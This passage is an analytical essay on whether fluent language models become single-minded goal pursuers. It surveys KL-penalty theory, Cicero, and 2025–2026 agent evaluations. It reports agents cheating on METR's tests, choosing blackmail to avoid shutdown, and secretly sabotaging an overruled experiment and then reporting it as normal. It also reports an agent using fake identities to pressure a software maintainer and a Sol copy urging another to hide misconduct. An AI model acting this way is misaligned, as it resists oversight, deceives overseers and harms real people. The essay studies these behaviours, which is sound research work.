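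To make DeepSeek-R1, a more useful model, the company began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced the model's performance.

A later experiment found a similar trade-off in models meant to reason in many languages. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a model rewarded during training for using the language of the question. When the researchers removed that reward, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. It could still write sentences, but someone who knew no English could no longer use it.

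In each case, the training put no value on the part of the language that drifted. This is a weaker conflict between fluency and the pursuit of a goal than TheAncientGeek's argument requires. An AI that wants people to release it has to send them messages they understand, so training for that goal would reward clear replies. But a reward for the result doesn't train it to keep its private reasoning readable, so drift threatens its overseers' ability to check its plans more than its own ability to talk. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning.

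A flawed scorer is a more direct threat to fluency. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score reasoning, because models learned to exploit the scorers' mistakes during long training. It used them to score general conversation only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since more training on those scores could lead to the same exploitation.

### Why the penalty may not keep an agent human-like

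Even a strict limit on KL divergence may fail to keep an agent close to the people it was supposed to resemble. The first reason Cohen and colleagues give is that developers can measure only the agent's divergence from an imitation of those people. Suppose a person never lies, but an imitation of that person lies once in a thousand times, and so does an agent trained from the imitation. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent does something the person never does.

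Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, which uses Solomonoff's method, as AIXI does, to predict what a trusted person will do. An agent then seeks reward, subject to a limit on its total divergence from the imitator. Let E be any event that has never happened before. The theorem says that when E happens, the agent has a way of getting almost the highest possible reward at a total divergence, in bits, of less than about

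K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K again stands for the length of the shortest program. U is the agent's goal, and a goal such as "add up the rewards" takes a very short program. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event E. The level of reward the agent aims for is v, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers a small amount of extra code.

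For example, one hypothesis about the trusted person might be that she always answers letters politely. A second program could answer letters politely until E happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. If this program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the original hypothesis. Since E has never happened, the two programs have always made the same predictions, so no evidence has lowered the second one's relative weight. When E does happen, the imitator must assign a probability of roughly one in a million to the person starting to maximise reward.

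An agent that seeks reward can turn that small chance into a certainty. This adds 20 bits of divergence once. Afterwards, the agent behaves just as the second program predicts, so the divergence grows by almost nothing more, however long the agent continues.

More data about the person barely helps. K(E) rises as the record gets longer, because the simplest events have already happened. But Cohen and his co-authors prove that it rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

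The theorem suggests that a perfect imitator of people needs only a small change to become a relentless maximiser, which supports the idea that one machine can combine the two traits. It proves that such a change can bring near-maximal reward, but not that training will find it. The result is frightening only if the best way to earn reward is something like seizing control of the reward, and if the agent is clever enough to see that. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, and Cohen and his co-authors call this the main limitation of their negative results.

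They therefore tried a related experiment with Mixtral, a real language model. An agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

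The researchers first tried a fixed penalty, but they couldn't find a good value for β. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They then gave it a strict budget for each whole conversation, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Ten nats are enough to make certain a pattern of behaviour that had a one-in-22,000 chance, and 20 nats are enough for one that had a one-in-485-million chance.

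With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing back, and the scorer gave an empty reply 0.5, a dependable reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. It used most of its budget near the beginning, because once both speakers had gone quiet, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

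Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from real teachers.

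This experiment is the clearest case of a goal destroying fluency despite a tight limit on how far the model can move. But the goal was poor because it gave half marks for silence. A scorer that gave silence no marks might have produced a talkative, flattering model. The experiment also didn't test one part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking itself being simple to describe, whereas silence is a simple strategy whatever reward it earns.

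Cohen and his co-authors propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates gives. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the pessimistic imitator gives it 0. The probabilities will often add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this imitator must stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, but one would help keep a fluent system from becoming a maximiser that does things the people it imitates would never do.

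### A planner with a separate speaker

Engineers can also keep the goal out of the language model and use a separate planner to decide what the model should talk about. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, a Meta program with this design. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, with no obligation to keep their promises, and then they all move at once.

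Cicero's planner predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's own moves. It then gives the speaker an "intent", meaning the moves planned for Cicero and the moves the message should encourage the other player to make. The speaker, a language model trained on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from human games, writes a message that fits the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, Cicero might ask Austria for support there. Filters then remove messages that look like nonsense, contradict the plan or seem likely to weaken Cicero's position.

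The planner predicts other players' moves with the same exponential formula. It multiplies the probability that a human would choose a move by e^(value/λ), where λ plays the role of β. As λ shrinks, the prediction shifts from typical human play to the strongest move. Staying close to human behaviour helped Cicero pursue its goal, as Meta's researchers had learned from an earlier program that trained by playing against copies of itself. That program was superhuman in a two-player version of the game without messages but did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

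Giving the speaker a plan also improved its messages. Experts rated 21 per cent of messages as high quality when the speaker had only the conversation, 29 per cent when it also had the board, and 37 per cent when it had the planner's intent as well. The language model also became better at predicting what people had written. A goal can therefore improve conversation, at least when the conversation is about carrying out a plan.

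Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who were not told that it was a machine. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Judging by the messages sent during play, nobody appeared to notice that it was a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues think this helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

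Cicero therefore talks well enough to pass as a person in a game and pursues a goal better than most people do. It still falls far short of a strong Turing test passer joined to AIXI. It rarely had to talk about anything outside the game, and its planner considered only how messages would affect the current turn, so it did not plan to build an ally's trust over several turns before betraying them.

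Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from talking. They ran 24 games in which the human players knew that at least one opponent was a machine, and Cicero won 20. Players recorded their planned moves before each round of negotiation. If a player then made a different move that someone else had suggested, the researchers counted it as successful persuasion. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent. The software used to find these cases missed some and miscounted others, but the gap is large.

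The players also became good at recognising Cicero, especially if they had met it before. They suspected it of lying in 14.4 per cent of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people. But by the software's count, Cicero broke its promises to people less often than they broke theirs to it. Some of its difficulty in persuading them may have come from their distrust of a player they recognised as a machine, rather than from a lack of skill.

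In another test, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 extra supply centres (the territories that decide the winner), which was within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. This suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics, though people may be easier to influence than copies of Cicero, so its messages may still have helped against humans.

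Cicero was fluent but not very eloquent. Its 2022 language model was probably the reason, since more recent models have been more persuasive than expert humans. Cicero's design would let engineers substitute a better language model without changing the planner's goal.

Designers could also keep the speaker and change the planner's goal, much as Armstrong imagined connecting an oracle to a machine with any goal. Cicero's designers found one obstacle to this. Their planner gave the speaker its real moves, partly to keep Cicero's messages honest. When those moves were hostile, the speaker sometimes had to work from unfamiliar instructions, because people who are about to attack someone rarely say so. A planner with a goal that people hate would have the same problem if it always gave the speaker its real plan. But it could give the speaker a friendly plan instead, and the speaker has learned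 from millions of examples of how people talk about such plans.

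## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the combination

Cicero's designers kept its planner and its speaker apart. In most later agents, a single language model does both jobs. The model writes text, and a program around it runs some of that text as commands and gives the model the results before it writes again. An agent repairing software might read a file, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. Its developers use reinforcement learning to train the model on long tasks, rewarding it when the finished work passes a check.

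Nobody built these agents to settle TheAncientGeek's question, so they are good evidence of what ordinary training is likely to produce. They are fluent, and the persuasion experiments showed that similar models can be more eloquent than experts. It is harder to tell how long they keep at a task, how much of their ability they put into it, and whether any goal outlasts the task.

### How long an agent can keep going

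METR, which tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures an agent's "time horizon". It gives the agent software tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of 11 hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, though it may finish them much faster. The horizon depends on both skill and persistence, because an agent would score poorly if it couldn't program or if it gave up easily.

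When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Scoring those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

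The cheating is better evidence about goal pursuit than the horizon is. METR detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. A model that cheats earns the score without doing what the task's author wanted, just as AIXI would fool a camera that counted its paperclips. But METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't measure a fixed trait. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says the check changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

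### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether models would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. According to The Decoder, the models worked as email agents with access to a company's sensitive data, and nobody checked what they sent. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Although nobody had told it to do anything malicious, Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled.

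In a text-only version of the test, Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time. Fortune (2025) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are too high to be occasional slips, and a quirk in one company's training can't explain them.

The blackmail test results are poor evidence about ordinary use. The model found a threat to itself and a secret that might remove it in the same set of emails, which must be rare in real offices. Anyone who read those emails in a novel would expect blackmail to follow, so a model trained to continue text might write the blackmail message because it suits the story. The test measured the model's willingness to use language to coerce someone, not its eloquence, and it couldn't show whether the blackmail would work because no real manager had to decide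 whether to give in.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests, and they looked for new failures. In one simulation, an agent running experiments for an AI company had objected to an experiment meant to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader had overruled the agent, and the experiment was about to start.

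The researchers ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its runs and hid this in 11. In one of those 11, it made sure that the experiment would change nothing, then reported that everything had gone normally. It disclosed what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many models interfered openly, however. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team each time.

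Lynch and his co-authors warn against using these figures to rank models. They searched deliberately for failures and adjusted this scenario mainly while watching Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might fail just as often in a scenario adjusted for it. With only 20 runs, 11 secret interventions are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent, even for this exact scenario.

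### A maintainer who refused

Agents have also used deception on real people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

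In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by inserting malicious code into a public software project. Any change to the code needs approval from a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after the project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also wrote to people directly to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but thought several of the attempts had come close to succeeding.

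Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The behaviour appeared in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 runs with Sol (3 per cent), and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent cases.

This is much closer to the machine TheAncientGeek doubted than anything that existed in 2014. The agent met an obstacle that only a person could remove, and it used language to try to persuade someone to remove it. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. It wrote fluently as several invented people but failed to persuade a maintainer whose role was to check the code. One refusal is far too little evidence to estimate how often such an attempt would work.

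AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. The instructions also didn't tell it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

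Other agents have acted against real people or organisations. Lynch and his co-authors describe one that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

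### How fully models pursue a goal

These incidents show agents going to great lengths for a task, but the researchers who measured goal pursuit directly found that models often do less than they can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

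(actual score − random score) ÷ (best score the model's abilities allow − random score)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. If random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and a model that could build one of 18 centimetres builds one of 17, the model's goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as it can, so the score measures effort separately from skill.

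The tasks involved stacking three to five imaginary blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging four readings would halve that error. To find the best score a model's abilities allowed, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking the model only to estimate a block's height, and then simulated an agent that used those skills fully.

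Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then carried on without them and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

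AIXI would never skip a free measurement that it expected to raise its reward. By that standard, these models were far from single-minded. But Everitt and his co-authors measured devotion only to the goal in the prompt. A model secretly devoted to some other goal might stack blocks just as carelessly. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, when several of the models were already months old. They left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the results of their own actions.

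### Keeping a goal under pressure

A single-minded agent would also keep its goal when others urged it to change. To test this, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

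Their main measure of drift compares how the model spends its budget with and without this pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that suit its goal when there is no pressure, and 60 per cent when there is, its drift score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

When the instructions only stated a goal of maximising profits, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted more than the two smaller ones. When the goal was to minimise emissions, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added a reminder that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one completely. The most effective messages appealed to values that developers train into models, for example by suggesting that more profit would help pension funds.

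Arike and his co-authors also tested whether an instrumental goal could replace the original one. They told the models to make money first so that they could reduce emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini often failed to return to its original goal after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned after as many as 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never bought stocks that conflicted with its original goal, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already had.

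A fluent model can therefore hold one assigned goal for a long time, even through a period when the opposite is rewarded. But how well it did so depended heavily on a few sentences in its instructions. The models read their goal as text alongside the rest of the conversation, so other text could weaken its influence, whereas AIXI's goal is part of its equation and can't be weakened by anything it reads. Further tests suggested that the weaker models drifted partly because they copied their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

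The study covers one simulated business and only goals given in a prompt. Its sessions were also short by current standards. In 2025, agents produced millions of tokens on engineering tasks that take an expert an hour. Arike and his co-authors advise against using their test to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for the best model.

### A wrong goal or a muddle

A machine that relentlessly pursued the wrong goal should make mistakes that all point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail more like a misaligned maximiser or more like a muddled person. They run a model many times on the same problem and split its error into two parts:

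error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 0, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 2 and 4 has an average answer of 3, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1, and its incoherence is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.1.

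The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, mostly with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were much less coherent than shorter ones, although about as many were correct.

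Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which means the models learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

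Hägele and his co-authors conclude that failures of future AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is good evidence against the idea that greater ability automatically makes a language model behave like AIXI. But variance can fall even as its share of a model's error rises. If a model's error falls from 10, half of it bias, to 1, of which 0.2 is bias, its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the variance itself falls from 5 to 0.8. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, as the researchers showed with up to 32 answers from o4-mini, though an agent can't average actions that it can't undo.

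A more serious limitation is that the main tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe the goals set in training matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias will come to dominate as the model improves. Sol's frequent cheating may be an example, because a test that can be passed by cheating rewards something other than good work. A model can also have a fixed goal and still guess wildly at a difficult chemistry question.

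The same measure can be applied to the acts of misconduct. Score a run 1 if the model does the forbidden thing and 0 if it doesn't, so that the right answer is always 0. If a proportion p of runs contain the act, the average squared error is p and the bias squared is p². The variance is p − p², so the incoherence is

(p − p²) ÷ p = 1 − p

Incoherence is therefore 0.04 for blackmail by Claude Opus 4, 0.45 for secret sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 0.79 for unsanctioned action by Mythos 5. The last figure is rough because the runs differed in their challenges and instructions. Blackmail was very consistent within its scenario, but that could be due to either a consistent goal or a scenario that leads nearly every model to the same reply.

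### Persistence, role-play or a lasting goal

The simplest explanation of the 2026 incidents is that the agents were persistently carrying out assigned tasks. This fits AISI's case well, because the agent sought something from the maintainer to solve its challenge, and AISI's account suggests no other reason. Such task persistence is the weakest of the three grades of goal pursuit, but it was enough to produce a campaign of deception. The explanation doesn't fit Gemini's secret sabotage, because that agent worked against its assigned task.

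Role-play might explain the sabotage. Anthropic's persona selection model is a version of the role-play view in which the traits of one character, the Assistant, largely determine how a chatbot behaves. In the sabotage simulation, the agent found messages showing that it had objected on principle and that the project leader had responded by restricting where it could post. A character with that history might well resort to sabotage, and Gemini could have been continuing to play that character.

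If so, one might expect the model to behave differently when it suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but with so few runs, that difference is far too small to support a conclusion. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

GPT-5.5's behavior in another simulation by Lynch and his co-authors is hard to explain by any single goal. The model worked on the laptop of Marcus, an invented founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 that investors didn't know about. In one run it sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, with a reassuring explanation that left out the $35,000. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run it refused to send the figure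 at all. In a third it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors while Marcus was away.

Neither obedience to Marcus nor honesty, as an agent's only goal, would explain why the model sometimes warned the investors and sometimes misled them. A mixture of preferences could produce all three results if small differences in what the model read changed which preference prevailed. This looks more like the many human-like motives Amodei describes than like a paperclip maximiser.

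Evidence for a lasting goal would have to show a model pursuing the same unassigned aim across different tasks, and preferably resisting attempts to train the aim away. Lynch and his co-authors found Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaging work in other simulated jobs, including one as a cybersecurity agent. That suggests a stable tendency to act secretly in certain kinds of conflict. Developers should take this seriously, but a tendency to use a method isn't a goal. Blackmail also became less common after further training, which would be surprising if the models had a fixed goal and could protect it.

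A model could, however, learn to behave well in tests because that serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that, for this reason, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, since developers who can catch cheating would probably also catch something worse. It would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which one copy of Sol tried to get another to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model's behaviour has improved or the model has just become better at avoiding detection.

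### Whether imitation is holding the models back

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's language models are not ruthless because they learned mainly by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He says an AI can achieve impressive things either by copying what skilled people do or by searching for actions that bring about some desired future. He calls the second method consequentialism, and it is the basis of AIXI and much reinforcement learning.

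Byrnes thinks that a search of this kind turns mild aims into ruthless ones. For example, the aim of not lying becomes the aim of not getting caught lying. He doesn't expect current language models to cause a catastrophe. But he claims that an AI can't get far beyond what people already know by imitating them, so developers who want superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism. They might do this by changing language models, but he thinks they will more likely invent a different kind of AI.

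To explain why imitation would eventually not be enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans developed science and industry without any outside teacher. To do the same, the models would need a way to select which of their new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on results, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from imitating people.

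The formula for training with a penalty shows how the restraint could weaken even in an ordinary chatbot. Suppose the original model deceives someone once for every 10,000 times it is honest in the same situation. Deception becomes as likely as honesty when its advantage in reward, divided by the penalty's weight β, reaches ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The advantage needed is therefore 9.2 when β is 1, but only 0.92 when β is 0.1. Byrnes's view would predict Sol's high rate of cheating if Sol had more reinforcement learning than earlier models, but METR's report does not compare how much they had.

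A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that people are consequentialists too. They plan, invent things and start companies, and their social instincts usually stop them from becoming ruthless. A model that has learned to imitate people might keep something like those instincts when reinforcement learning makes it better at planning. In another essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes grants that language models already behave to some extent like creatures that care about approval. He notes that optimists see this as a reason for hope, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models grow more powerful.

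Byrnes also replied to the commenter that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process by which Joe learns. If that is right, a model that learns for itself will need some other method of learning, and it may not acquire human restraint that way. The commenter's point is still a good objection to the stronger claim that anything that learns for itself must be ruthless, because human brains learn for themselves and usually aren't ruthless.

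Reinforcement learning can also strengthen restraint, because developers can punish deception as well as reward success. Whether this teaches honesty depends on how often they notice the deception. Suppose a lie adds 1 point to a model's score if it goes undetected and subtracts 5 if someone catches it. Lying then raises the expected score whenever the chance of detection is below one in six, and training will reinforce the lies that the checks are most likely to miss. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol to make its written reasoning look better. Punishing a model for what it writes there would encourage it to stop revealing its intentions, and its overseers would lose one of their best ways of discovering them.
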